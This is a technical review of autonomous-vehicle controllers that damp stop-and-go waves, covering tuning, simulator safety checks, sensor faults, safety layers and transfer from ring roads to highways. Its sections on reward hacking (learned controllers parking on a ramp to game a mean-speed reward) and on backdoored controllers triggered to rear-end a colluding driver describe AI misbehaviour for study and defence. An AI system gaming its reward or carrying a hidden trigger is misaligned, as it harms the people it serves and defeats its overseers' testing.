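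Tuning a controller can affect its performance more than the choice of design. *Increasing Traffic Throughput by Controlling Autonomous Vehicles at Low Penetration Rates* (2019) reports simulations on a track where uniform flow is 15 m/s and uncontrolled waves reduce the average speed to 11.38 m/s. One car running FollowerStopper with default settings raised the average to 14.06 m/s over 20 minutes. With optimised settings, the average reached 14.52 m/s.

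Two other optimised controllers, one linear and one based on the IDM, reached 14.41 and 14.47 m/s. Tuning FollowerStopper thus made about four times as much difference as choosing between the three optimised designs. A team that trains its own network for thousands of runs but takes the settings for the other controllers from older papers could mistake the effect of tuning for an advantage of learning.

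Delay could also change the ranking. EnduRL assumes perfect sensing with no delay. In *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, McClain and Bhadani (2025) simulated a ring of IDM drivers with a known delay. Waves appeared earlier than without the delay, but a single car with FollowerStopper still prevented them. Nobody has shown the same for the controllers of Poudel and colleagues, who list delay as future work.

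### Does it matter where the controlled cars are?

In *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*, Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2023) analyzed a ring with two types of driver, one that amplifies slow ripples and one that damps them. They proved that if the share of damping vehicles exceeds a critical value, small disturbances die out whatever the order of the cars. Below that value, traffic is unstable once the ring has enough cars. This result helps explain why Chou and colleagues found that placement mattered so little.

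A ripple going round the ring is multiplied by each car's response in turn, so the order of the cars doesn't change the overall effect. For the ripple to die out, the damping cars must together shrink it by more than the other cars enlarge it, at every frequency.

The critical share depends heavily on how strongly the controlled cars damp ripples. One strongly damping car can be enough for the 22-car ring, but linear adaptive cruise control with the earlier 1.5-second setting barely damps slow ripples. For the same human drivers at the same speed, Hayat and colleagues' formula gives a critical share of about 54% for cars with this controller.

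That figure is for a very long ring, and a ring of 22 cars would probably need a smaller share. Hayat and colleagues also conclude that an effective damping car should respond little to the gap except when safety requires it, which fits the success of holding a well-chosen speed.

The theorem doesn't limit how large disturbances become before they fade, which can depend on where the controlled cars are placed. With four controlled cars in a row, a ripple can pass through 18 human drivers before it reaches the next controlled car. If each driver amplifies it by 3%, it grows by 70%. With the four cars evenly spaced, it passes through at most five human drivers and grows by at most 16%.

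EnduRL placed all its controlled cars in a row on the ring, so its results may understate what the same number of cars could do if spread out. The new controller's followers need to be near one another, but cars using the hand-designed controllers or the earlier learned one do not.

### Automated cars that nobody trained to smooth traffic

The controllers compared so far are designed to remove traffic waves. Ordinary automated cars are built to carry passengers safely and comfortably, and they affect traffic only as a side effect. Results for one group don't apply to the other, even though papers often call both "AVs".

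Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, used recorded driving to study ordinary automated cars. Their data consisted of about 10.7 million overlapping four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, from sources including Waymo and Lyft. They fitted the IDM to each recording and trained a network to generate suitable parameters for a given traffic state and pair of vehicles. They then used these parameters to simulate cars on a single-lane ring at many densities.

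Automated cars with parameters for traffic at 10 m/s kept longer time gaps than people, and adding more of them did not clearly raise the ring's capacity. With parameters for 20 and 30 m/s, they kept shorter gaps, and capacity rose as more were added. But on a congested ring, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow with all three sets of parameters. The usual 22-car ring is congested and slower than 10 m/s, so ordinary automated cars would probably reduce its flow.

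Lyu and colleagues caution that the shorter gaps at higher speeds may be partly due to location, since most of the high-speed recordings were made on highways. Their comparison therefore covers different places as well as different kinds of driver.

They also calculated how much a disturbance grows along a line of 100 vehicles. At 10 m/s, with many automated cars close together, it grew by a factor of about 3.5 or less in 95% of cases. At 30 m/s it hardly grew. The disturbances that grew at 10 m/s had periods of about a minute or more. In the 22-car example, a driver meets the longest possible wave about every 26 seconds, so these slower disturbances might not appear on a ring that small.

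Clustering made the growth worse, which seems to contradict Hayat and colleagues. But Hayat and colleagues assume each car follows the same rule regardless of which car is ahead, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' data, automated cars drove differently behind other automated cars than behind human drivers. Rearranging the cars therefore changed how they drove as well as their order.

A learned controller may not learn to smooth traffic. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained one to follow recorded highway drivers. Its reward covered only the controlled car's own safety, comfort, following distance, speed and fuel use. No car drove behind it in training, so it could not learn to help one.

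The team tested this controller in a long line of cars behind a simulated leader, not on a ring. Replacing 25% of the human drivers raised road capacity by 0.8%, and replacing all of them raised it by 7.5%. The choice of time gap affected capacity more. In fully automated traffic, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60% of the cars used a 1-second gap and 1,508 when 60% used a 2-second gap.

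EnduRL's 29% gain with 5% of cars controlled is not directly comparable to Kumar and colleagues' 0.8% gain with 25%, because the two studies measured different effects. In EnduRL, the controlled car recovers flow lost to waves. Kumar and colleagues measured the most traffic a road can carry, which depends mainly on how closely the cars follow one another.

*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) uses learned controllers that choose when to change lanes on a simulated three-lane ring 1,000 m long, with 25, 50 or 75% of vehicles automated. Densities range from about 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, at most half the density of the usual ring, and the experiment leaves out fully congested traffic. It therefore complements the single-lane comparisons but doesn't show which controller best removes a dense stop-and-go wave.

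### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give the controllers equal information. If a new controller receives data from 50 m ahead, give its rivals the same data or also test the new one without it. EnduRL has no test of its controller without the predictor, so the benefit of learning can't be separated from the benefit of looking further ahead. A set speed for FollowerStopper counts as information too.

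2. Tune them equally. Allow each controller a similar number of trial runs in the same traffic, then test all of them in traffic that none of them was tuned on. If the test has many controlled cars, retrain or retune every controller for that number, or report the original and retuned versions separately.

3. Use the same disturbances. Fix their times, strengths and drivers in advance and replay them for every controller. In CARL, the disturbances depend on the drivers' gaps, so a controller that changes the gaps also changes the test. Include runs without disturbances, which show whether a controller was weak from the start or only fragile.

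4. Put one controller in each row. Its throughput, TTC, longest gap and fuel use should all come from the same trained network in the same runs. A team with separate safety and efficiency versions needs two complete rows.

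## How learned controllers fail

Traffic on Poudel and colleagues' ring slowed to below walking pace when several cars used the earlier learned controller, which was obvious from the speeds. Other failures are easier to miss. A controller can earn a high score by driving in a way nobody wanted. It can look safe only because the simulator brakes for it, or work only with perfect sensors. Someone can also tamper with its training so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears.

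### High scores for unwanted driving

Training raises the reward in whatever way works, including ways the engineer never considered. For example, with the ring reward that Wu and colleagues used, a controller can raise its score slightly by tailgating.

On a single-lane ring, a learned controller gains nothing from more harmful tricks, such as parking, because a parked car soon stops everyone and the mean speed drops to zero. On a road with ramps or several lanes, some drivers can go fast while others wait, so a high mean speed doesn't guarantee good traffic for everyone.

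Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested a misspecified reward on a highway merge simulated in Flow, not on a ring. Simulated human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The learned controller set the automated cars' acceleration based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The researchers wanted short commutes with little acceleration but deliberately replaced commute time in the reward with mean speed.

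Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks parked the automated car on the ramp, which scored higher even though its passengers would never arrive. As a hypothetical example, suppose 19 cars travel at 10 m/s and slow to 9 m/s when a twentieth joins them. If the twentieth car merges, the mean speed is 9 m/s. If it stays parked on the ramp, the mean is (19 × 10 + 0)/20 = 9.5 m/s.

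The controllers switched suddenly from merging to parking as the networks grew, so the change was hard to predict from results with smaller networks. When Pan and colleagues let the controller choose its acceleration more precisely, the score stayed about the same but the intended outcome got worse.

They tested four flawed traffic rewards in total:

| Flaw in the reward | Did the intended outcome get worse? |
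|---|---|
| Mean speed in place of commute time | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes |
| Penalty on acceleration too small | No |

The last row fits what Yan and colleagues found on the ring, where a controller trained without any acceleration penalty still removed the waves.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers automatically. They measured how differently a suspect network and a small network that people had checked would act in the same situations. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a bad network as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. For the mean-speed reward, three methods scored between 53% and 71%. The best result on any traffic task was 89%, but every method fell below 60% on at least one task.

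A parked car is easy to see in a plot of every vehicle's position. Automatic detection is more useful when there are too many controllers to inspect by hand, or when the bad behaviour is less obvious than parking.

### Keeping a flawed reward in check

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied how to train safely on an imperfect reward, using the same kind of merge rather than a ring road. They call the training reward a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under ordinary driving. They say reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a controller that does worse on the true goal than the ordinary driver did.

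Mean speed passes this test as a proxy. When cars drive like people, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The link breaks when a car parks on a ramp indefinitely, which people hardly ever do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the controller for spending time in situations that are rare in ordinary driving:

training score = proxy reward − λ × √D

D compares how often the controller gets into each situation with how often that situation occurs in ordinary driving. It is the average ratio of the two frequencies, weighted by the time the controller spends in each situation, minus 1. A situation that takes up 10% of the controller's time but only 0.1% of ordinary driving adds 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9 to D. λ sets the strength of the penalty and must be larger when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true goal.

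Their "ordinary driver" was a network trained to imitate the IDM. The results are medians of five training runs, scored on the true goal in thousands, with values closer to zero being better:

| Controller | Score on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the IDM | −2.28 |
| Trained on mean speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on mean speed with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

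A parked car's commute keeps getting longer for as long as the simulation runs, so the score of −57.38 doesn't mean that traffic was physically 25 times worse. The team also chose training settings that would make the failure appear when no penalty was applied, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often an ordinary project would run into it.

The score depends heavily on the penalty's strength, λ. With a quarter of the best λ, the score fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. With five times the best λ, it was still −1.85, so a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak. But finding the best λ requires measuring the true goal, and a team that can measure commute time in its simulator can reward shorter commutes directly.

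On a ring, this penalty for departing from ordinary driving could discourage the steady traffic that the experiment aims for. Human driving there ends in stop-and-go waves, so long periods of steady traffic are rare. A hand-designed controller that already damps waves, such as FollowerStopper, would probably be a better reference than human driving.

The simplest protection in ring experiments is to judge the controller by quantities that its reward leaves out. If the reward is based on mean speed, the team should also check the gaps between cars and each car's own progress. It should repeat these checks after switching to a larger neural network, even if the smaller one passed.

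### Crashes that the simulator prevents

By default, SUMO lowers a commanded speed that exceeds the driver model's safe speed, and it also limits acceleration and braking, according to its manual page *Change Vehicle State*. A setting called the speed mode turns these checks on and off. Its value is the sum of the numbers for the checks that are on: 1 for safe speed, 2 for maximum acceleration, 4 for maximum braking, 8 for right of way and 16 for red lights. The default is 31, with all five on.

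Flow has its own named settings:

| Flow setting | Value | Enforces the safe speed | Limits acceleration and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| right_of_way (the default) | 25 | Yes | No |
| obey_safe_speed | 1 | Yes | No |
| no_collide | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| all_checks | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| aggressive | 0 | No | No |

By default, Flow keeps a car at a safe speed but lets it brake as hard as necessary to reach that speed. According to the code's comments, this prevents custom driver models from crashing. But it also lets a controller approach a stopped car far too fast and still avoid a crash by braking harder than any real car could.

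SUMO handles braking more realistically with all its checks on than with Flow's default. In a 2018 reply on the SUMO mailing list, Jakob explains that with all the checks on, the braking limit takes priority over the safe speed. A controller that needs impossible braking should therefore crash with all the checks on, but not with Flow's default. The same controller could have a perfect safety record in one study and a poor one in another if the studies use different checks.

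Flow also has fail-safes, which are off by default. One stops the car within a single time step if it is about to hit the car ahead. At 5 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, that is a deceleration of 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. This fail-safe acts only when the gap is down to roughly 0.75 m.

Another fail-safe, called safe_velocity, caps the speed:

speed cap = 2 × gap / time step + (leader's speed − own speed) − 2 × delay × own speed

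Wu and colleagues describe a fail-safe based on braking distance, but the formula for its speed cap contains no braking rate. With the usual 6.82 m gap, both cars at 4.82 m/s and a delay of one second, the cap is about 127 m/s, or 456 km/h. If the car ahead is stationary and the following car is moving at 4.82 m/s, the cap takes effect only when the gap is below about 1 m. The following car needs 2.6 m to stop if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², SUMO's default for passenger cars.

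Flow's version of FollowerStopper has this fail-safe switched on. Teams that compare it with a learned controller should check that both controllers' commands go through the same safety code, because otherwise they are partly comparing fail-safes.

Researchers can detect hidden interventions in the data. For vehicles whose commands pass through its fail-safes, Flow stores the acceleration before and after each override, so they can count how often the two differ. Decelerations of more than about 8 or 9 m/s² are another sign, because ordinary tyres can't produce them on a dry road. A useful safety report would give the share of time steps with an override and the largest correction.

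The most direct test is to run the trained controller again with the checks off. In SUMO this requires setting the speed mode to 96, because a setting of 0 still enforces the speed limit. The experimenter must also decide what counts as a crash. SUMO registers a collision whenever a vehicle gets closer to the one ahead than its minimum gap, 2.5 m by default, even if the cars never touch. The simulated drivers in the 22-car example stop 2 m behind one another, so SUMO could count an ordinary jam as a series of collisions. It has an option to count only physical contact.

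Safety checks during training can also prevent a controller from learning to avoid dangerous commands. If the simulator corrects every such command without a penalty, the controller receives the reward for the corrected action, and training does not discourage the original command. Subtracting something from the reward for every override would discourage it.

### Errors in the sensors

Ring studies often test controllers with noise, usually random changes in the cars' acceleration. Wang and colleagues, for example, added such noise to every vehicle and let a wave grow for 300 seconds. Their controller, which they calculated from a traffic model rather than trained, then removed the wave in about 100 seconds. This shows that the controller copes with unsteady driving, but not how it behaves when it receives a wrong speed or gap.

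A small constant error can be serious. Suppose a controlled car on the 22-car ring holds the ideal speed of 4.82 m/s, ignores the gap, and has a speedometer that reads slightly wrong. The other 21 drivers adjust to its actual speed, and the controlled car gets whatever road is left over:

| Speedometer error | Actual speed (m/s) | Controlled car's gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.2 m/s too high | 4.62 | 10.9 |
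| None | 4.82 | 6.8 |
| Reads 0.2 m/s too low | 5.02 | 2.5 |
| Reads 0.3 m/s too low | 5.12 | 0.4 |

The data loggers in the Arizona cars read about 0.2 m/s too low on average, so errors of this size are realistic. The problem would be hard to see in the mean speed, which changes by only a few per cent, but it is clear in the gap.

A controller that also responds to the gap is much less sensitive to errors in its speed readings. With Cui and colleagues' method and a correction of 1.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of difference from the ideal speed, a reading 0.2 m/s too low shortens the car's gap only to about 5.9 m. Learned ring controllers also receive the gap, but how strongly they respond to it depends on their training.

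Random errors that change from one reading to the next do less harm because they largely cancel out. With the same correction, a random error of 0.1 m/s would change the acceleration by at least 0.15 m/s² at each step. This makes the ride jerky but hardly changes the gap.

No controller can remove disturbances that don't cancel out across the cars, and *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* proves that they accumulate. On a real track the gaps can't drift like this, because their total length is fixed. A controller could still face a similar problem if it estimated the gap by adding up speed differences over time instead of measuring it. An error of 0.13 m/s in the closing speed, typical of the Arizona video, would make the estimate wrong by 1.3 m after ten seconds.

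### Delays, missing data and slow brakes

In Wu and colleagues' model, the controller receives every signal without delay. In the 22-car example, if the controlled car with the correction of 1.5 m/s² made all its responses half a second late, it would pass on 51% of the fastest-growing ripple instead of 50%, so it would damp waves almost as well.

When the delay exceeds 0.64 seconds, the car becomes unstable by itself. Each correction arrives so late that it pushes the speed past the target, so the car speeds up and slows down about every 2.6 seconds, with larger swings each time. Without the extra correction, the same car would tolerate a delay of about 1.3 seconds. The strong response that helps a controller damp waves therefore also makes it more sensitive to delay.

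The simple rule that Yan and colleagues derived from their network would have a similar problem. It always accelerates or brakes at three quarters of the maximum rate. If that rate is 0.75 m/s² and the delay is half a second, the speed overshoots the target by about 0.4 m/s in each direction and completes a cycle every two seconds. In a plot of the controlled car's speed, a delay problem appears as a regular oscillation much faster than that of a traffic wave, which takes more than 20 seconds to travel around this ring.

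Slow brakes affect stability differently from a delay. If the car starts to respond immediately but takes time to reach the full acceleration, the strong correction stays stable even when the response is several seconds slow. Slow brakes are still dangerous because they lengthen the stopping distance. At 4.82 m/s, every half second lost before the brakes take full effect adds about 2.4 m, more than a third of the average gap.

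The longer a data dropout lasts, the more trouble it causes. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² during a one-second dropout, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m before the controller gets a new reading. If the dropout lasts two seconds, the leader stops before it ends, and the gap shrinks by about 5.8 m.

A false reading can be worse than none, as Koerten and colleagues' simulator study showed when a controller received a false gap of 1,000 m. That controller was hand-designed, but a learned one could behave even less predictably. No gap can be longer than 150 m on a 260 m ring with 22 cars, so a network's training there would not have included a reading of 1,000 m.

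There is little evidence about how learned controllers perform with faulty sensors. McClain and Bhadani tested delay on FollowerStopper, which is not a learned controller, and Poudel and colleagues assumed perfect sensing. A team can fill this gap with little extra work by repeating its final test with delayed, biased and missing observations, introducing one fault at a time and increasing it until the controller fails. This shows how large a fault the controller can tolerate, which is more informative than a pass at one chosen level.

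SUMO can also make its simulated human drivers less perfect. A vehicle can make a new decision only once a second, for example, instead of at every simulation step, and an optional "driverstate" device adds errors to a driver's perception of the gap and the speed difference. According to SUMO's manual, collisions can occur when drivers want a time gap shorter than the interval between their decisions. Because these settings can cause crashes even without a learned controller, the all-human ring needs the same test for comparison.

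Training with varied delays and errors should make a controller more tolerant of them, but probably also more cautious. A network with memory has an advantage because it can compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones. A simple rule that ignores physically impossible readings is more dependable than training the controller to handle them.

### Tampering with a trained controller

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants by influencing the network's training. It makes the network respond to one rare pattern of speeds and gaps with a harmful acceleration. The controller drives normally in all other traffic, so it can pass every ordinary test.

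Wang, Sarkar, Maniatakos and Jabari explored backdoor attacks on learned traffic controllers in *Stop-and-Go* (2020). *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems* (2023) describes an attack on a simulated 230 m ring with 21 vehicles. One vehicle has a learned controller that observes only that vehicle and the car ahead.

Without tampering, this controller removes the waves about 50 seconds after it takes over, and traffic settles at around 3.8 m/s, close to the uniform-flow speed of 3.95 m/s for the drivers in the 22-car example at this density. The tampering is meant to make the car rear-end the vehicle ahead, whose human driver is part of the scheme. The paper calls this an insurance attack.

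The attack is possible because the driver ahead partly controls what the automated car observes. That driver can carry it out on the day by driving in the right pattern, without breaking into the car's computer.

A ring controller has so few inputs that it is practical to search them systematically for a backdoor, which averages over ordinary traffic can't reveal. Trying 100 values of the car's own speed, 500 gaps and 200 relative speeds gives ten million combinations, which a computer can run through a small network in minutes. Any combination where the controller accelerates hard towards a close, slower car is worth investigating. The search could still miss a trigger narrower than the steps between values, or one that depends on a sequence of observations in a network with memory.

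*Stop-and-Go* cites activation clustering, an existing detection method that sorts training examples by the activity they produce inside the network and looks for a suspicious group. The method needs the training data, which a team that downloads a finished controller may not have.

The 2023 paper's defence is smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations so that a narrow trigger rarely matches. For example, if the trigger needs a gap within 0.1 m of a certain value and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, only about one reading in six would match even when the attacker drives perfectly, and each reading lasts a tenth of a second. The noise also makes the observations less accurate, so the designer has to find a level that is strong enough to spoil the trigger but weak enough to leave the controller useful. Smoothing helps less against a trigger that covers a wide range of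 gaps.

SUMO's safe-speed check could hide a backdoor in a controller, just as it hides ordinary unsafe driving, because the simulator would block the harmful command. Tests for tampering therefore also need to run with the check turned off.

### Limiting the command to a safe range

Any of these failures becomes dangerous when the controller commands an acceleration that is too high for the gap. A safety layer is separate software between the controller and the pedals that checks each command. It passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe value.

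Unlike the fail-safes in the simulator, a layer for a real car has to assume brakes that exist. A simple version calculates the gap the car needs if its leader suddenly brakes to a stop:

required gap = 1 m + 0.5 s × own speed + own speed² / (2 × own braking) − leader's speed² / (2 × leader's braking)

The half second allows for delay, and the 1 m is a reserve. When both cars travel at 4.82 m/s, the answer depends on the assumptions about braking:

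| Assumption | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| Both cars can brake at 4.5 m/s² | 3.4 |
| Own car 3 m/s², leader 4.5 m/s² | 4.7 |
| Own car 3 m/s², leader stops instantly | 7.3 |

If the designer assumes equal braking but the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet track, the layer allows gaps that are 1.3 m too short. It would report no violation, because its formula relies on the same assumption.

Waiting until the gap reaches the required value and then braking fully would be safe but rough. A control barrier function makes the response gradual. It takes the margin, which is the actual gap minus the required gap, and limits how fast it may shrink:

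rate of change of margin ≥ −κ × margin

With κ set to 1 per second, a margin of 2 m may shrink no faster than 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m no faster than 0.5 m/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all. If the margin starts above zero and the car can always obey the rule, the margin never becomes negative.

In the table row with a required gap of 4.7 m, the margin at the usual gap of 6.8 m is 2.1 m. While the leader holds a steady speed, the layer lets the controlled car accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If the leader brakes at 4.5 m/s², the controlled car must immediately brake at 1.3 m/s² or more, regardless of the network's output.

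### What the protection costs

That calculation uses the leader's acceleration, which is hard to measure. A layer without this information must allow for the leader braking as hard as possible at any moment. With κ at 1 per second, the car then needs a gap of 9.5 m at 4.82 m/s, which leaves less road for the other drivers.

If only one of the 22 cars has such a safety layer, the steady speed falls about 2%, from 4.82 to 4.70 m/s. If all 22 have it, the speed falls 29%, to 3.44 m/s. That is only slightly faster than the average of about 3.2 m/s on Poudel and colleagues' all-human ring at the same density, where repeated disturbances kept traffic unsteady. A safety layer that barely slows traffic in a test with one car could therefore cancel the benefit of smoothing if every car had it.

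Much of this drawback comes from the choice of κ. At 5 per second, the necessary gap is only 5.7 m, less than the cars already keep, so the layer has no drawback in steady traffic. But it intervenes later and brakes harder, which is less comfortable and could start a new wave behind the car.

The layer can also interfere with smoothing. To absorb a wave, a controlled car has to keep rolling towards slower traffic. At 4.82 m/s, with braking of 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 7.3 m to do this safely if the cars ahead are standing still. If the gap is shorter, the layer makes the car slow down and pass part of the wave on. A controller trained without the layer may not leave enough room, so adding the layer afterwards can change its results in traffic.

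One answer is to include the barrier function in training, as *Beyond Safety Filtering (2026)* does for connected and automated vehicles. On a ring, a controller trained this way could learn to open its gap before a wave arrives, because it would lose speed whenever the safety layer intervened. It would also make fewer unsafe requests, which matters if the layer fails.

There may also be no safe command. If a car is too close and too fast, the rule may require braking at 6 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². A layer is called recursively feasible if having a safe command now guarantees one at every later step. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles (2026)* addresses this property for several learning vehicles at once. The braking-distance formula is recursively feasible under its own assumptions, because full braking remains safe as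 long as the margin was positive initially. This no longer holds if the brakes are weaker than assumed or if another car cuts in and shortens the gap.

The safety layer's guarantee covers only the gap to the car ahead. To prevent a collision with that car, the layer may brake so sharply that the driver behind hits the controlled car. Accounting for that driver would require a rear-facing sensor and an assumption about human reaction times, which vary far more than brakes do.

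The layer also depends on the sensors. If a sensor gave a false gap of 1,000 m, the layer would calculate a large margin and let the controller accelerate. It therefore needs its own source of data, such as a second distance sensor, and a rule to use the shorter reading when the two disagree.

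## From the ring to the highway

A controlled car has more influence over traffic on a ring than on a highway. Other drivers can't pass it on the ring, whereas on a highway they can change lanes. On a highway it affects only the traffic behind it, but on a ring its slowdowns travel all the way round and reach it from the front. It also meets the same wave on every lap of the ring, while each highway wave passes it only once.

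Researchers have moved ring-trained controllers onto simulated highways with some success. In November 2022, a team ran a learned controller in more than 80 cars on a real highway, but had trained it on recorded highway driving, not on a ring. Traffic close behind those cars was smoother than traffic further back. It is hard to say how much of the difference the controller caused, because nobody knows how traffic would have moved without it.

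### What the circle changes

If the controlled car in the 22-car example keeps a gap of 20 m instead of 6.8 m, the steady speed on the ring stays 13% lower for as long as the car keeps that gap. On an open road, the traffic ahead continues at 4.82 m/s regardless. The cars behind are delayed by less than three seconds, the time it takes to cover the extra 13 m, and then follow at the same speed as before. Long gaps reduce flow substantially only when many cars keep them. With one such car in every 22, flow at that speed would be about 5% lower.

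Following closely also pays less on a highway, because it does nothing for the cars ahead.

A gap is also hard to keep on a road with several lanes. A car that drives 1 m/s slower than its leader for a minute opens a gap of 60 m. If another car moves into the middle of that gap, the controlled car is left with about 28 m and has to slow down again to rebuild it.

The ring also differs from a highway in how often the controlled car can act on the same wave. If a wave on a ring shrinks by 20% on every lap, 11% of it is left after ten laps. On a highway, the controlled car acts on the wave once, and the drivers behind it then amplify what remains. If the car halves a ripple and each driver amplifies it by 3%, as in the 22-car example, the ripple is back to its original size after 23 or 24 cars.

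On an open road of limited length, every wave eventually leaves at the upstream end. Kreidieh (2022) concludes in *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic* that congestion lasts on such a road only if something keeps disturbing the traffic, such as a ramp or a closed lane. A highway controller therefore has to deal with new waves repeatedly, while a ring controller can remove one wave and then keep others from forming.

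### Recreating the loop by radio

A car on a straight road can get some of the ring's feedback back if it knows what is happening behind it. In *Virtual Rings on Highways*, a controlled car receives the speed of a human-driven car several places further back by radio and responds to it:

acceleration = α × (target speed for the gap − own speed) + β × (leader's speed − own speed) + β_B × (speed of the car behind − own speed)

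The first car in the line now responds to the last one, as it would on a circle. Suppose β is 0.5, β_B is 0.3, and the controlled car is going 18 m/s, with its leader at 16 m/s and the car further back at 20 m/s. If the gap is right for the car's speed, the first term is zero. The last term then reduces the car's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.4 m/s², so the drivers behind have a smaller slowdown to amplify.

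In one of the paper's simulations, a single car of this kind made the last car in the line slow down less than the first. When a large share of the cars were automated but responded only to traffic ahead, the last car slowed about as much as the first.

Gentler braking also brings the controlled car closer to its leader, so it has less room to brake gently in dense traffic than on an empty stretch. A feedback loop can itself be unstable if its signals arrive late or it responds too strongly. The paper therefore includes delays in its model and calculates which coefficient values keep traffic stable.

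### Training on a large ring for a highway with a ramp

Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen were the first to test whether ring training carries over to a highway, in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They simulated a single-lane highway 700 m long, with 2,000 vehicles an hour arriving on the main road and 100 an hour on a ramp. The merging cars kept setting off waves.

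The training ring was very different from the usual one. It was 1,400 m around and held 50 vehicles, to match the highway's density. The simulation disturbed cars near one fixed point at regular intervals, as often as cars would have merged from the ramp. The learned controller drove the automated cars in only half of the ring, and in the other half they drove like the simulated humans. This probably weakened an unrealistic effect of the ring, where a controlled car's actions later affect the traffic ahead of it.

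One central network controlled all the automated cars. It received each car's speed and the speeds and gaps of its neighbours in front and behind, so a real version would need radio links.

The team trained the network on the ring, then continued training it on the highway. It did better there than human driving from the start, and its score didn't drop sharply as training continued. The team calls the ring a "warm start", meaning that the network begins highway training with useful behavior instead of random behavior.

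With 10% of vehicles automated, waves almost disappeared, average speed nearly doubled and throughput rose by 13%. In Kreidieh's thesis, waves cut the throughput of human traffic from 2,000 to 1,604 vehicles an hour, so a 13% rise recovers about half of the loss. These results appear to come from networks that had also been trained on the highway, so they don't show what ring training achieves alone.

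The automated cars achieved this partly by acting like a ramp meter, the traffic light that limits how many cars can enter a highway. When a wave formed near the merge, those near the start of the road slowed or stopped, holding back the traffic behind them until the jam had partly cleared. Throughput also rose, which shows that they did more than move the queue elsewhere. But the near-doubling of average speed probably overstates how much time drivers saved, because speed was measured within 700 m and the average leaves out drivers still waiting to enter.

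No controller could learn this trick on an ordinary ring, because there is no incoming traffic to hold back.

### Adding lane changes to the ring

Roads with several lanes are harder for a learned controller. In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried to prepare a controller for them by training it on a single-lane ring that they had changed in two ways.

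The researchers first lengthened the ring in stages. They began training with one automated car on a ring of 250 to 360 m. They then used the resulting network as the starting point for a ring twice as long with two automated cars, and so on up to four. With more automated cars on a longer ring, the effects of one car's actions are less likely to travel around the ring and reach it from the front. On the larger rings, networks trained in stages scored up to 10% higher than networks trained there from scratch.

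Second, they added and removed cars at random. A new car entered at the average speed of the traffic and took half of an existing gap, like a driver cutting in. Removing a car imitated a driver leaving the lane.

The reward measured how far each automated car's speed was from the uniform-flow speed, which is easy to calculate on a ring. A highway with ramps and several lanes has no such speed. This didn't matter in the test, because the reward is used only in training. The trained network's only inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, sampled five times at two-second intervals.

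The team then put the networks, without further training, into 5% of the vehicles in a calibrated simulation of a mile of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. The frequency of lane changes in training made a large difference:

| Lane changes during ring training | Result on the simulated highway |
|---|---|
| None | Frequent stop-and-go waves |
| As often as on the highway | Most waves disappeared |
| Four times as often | Less time spent stopped, but very long gaps, lower speed and lower throughput |

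The last row also shows a weakness in the team's main measure, the average time each vehicle spent standing still. An overly cautious controller can lower that figure while making journeys slower.

Much of the improvement from training on longer rings came with the increase from one automated car to two, and adding more automated cars helped little. This is encouraging for limiting training compute, since the longest ring needed to be only two or three times the usual size.

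Both studies support the conclusion that ring training can transfer to an open road in simulation if the designer adds the highway's disturbances to the ring. Formulas simulated the human drivers in both training and testing, so neither study tests whether the controllers transfer to traffic with real drivers.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained directly on a simulation of Interstate 210 instead of a ring, with a low speed limit at the far end to create waves. With 10% of vehicles automated, average fuel use fell by 25% without a loss of throughput. The controller was trained only with a 5 m/s limit, but at other limits it performed about as well as FollowerStopper when FollowerStopper was given the correct speed. The learned controller had to infer that speed from its own speed, the speed of the vehicle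 ahead and the gap between them.

### Learned controllers in real vehicles

The first real vehicles with a learned traffic controller were small. In 2019, Jang and others trained automated vehicles in a simulated roundabout, adding a little noise to the sensor readings, and then used the trained neural network unchanged on toy-sized roads. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) addresses the same step from simulation to hardware with adversarial learning, in which training includes an opponent designed to make the controller fail.

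The CIRCLES Consortium then tested a learned controller in four full-sized cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, before the 100-car test. Jang and colleagues report that this controller saved about 11% of energy in simulation. The road test served mainly to check the simulator. When the team replayed the cars' recorded journeys in it, the simulated behaviour matched the real behaviour well.

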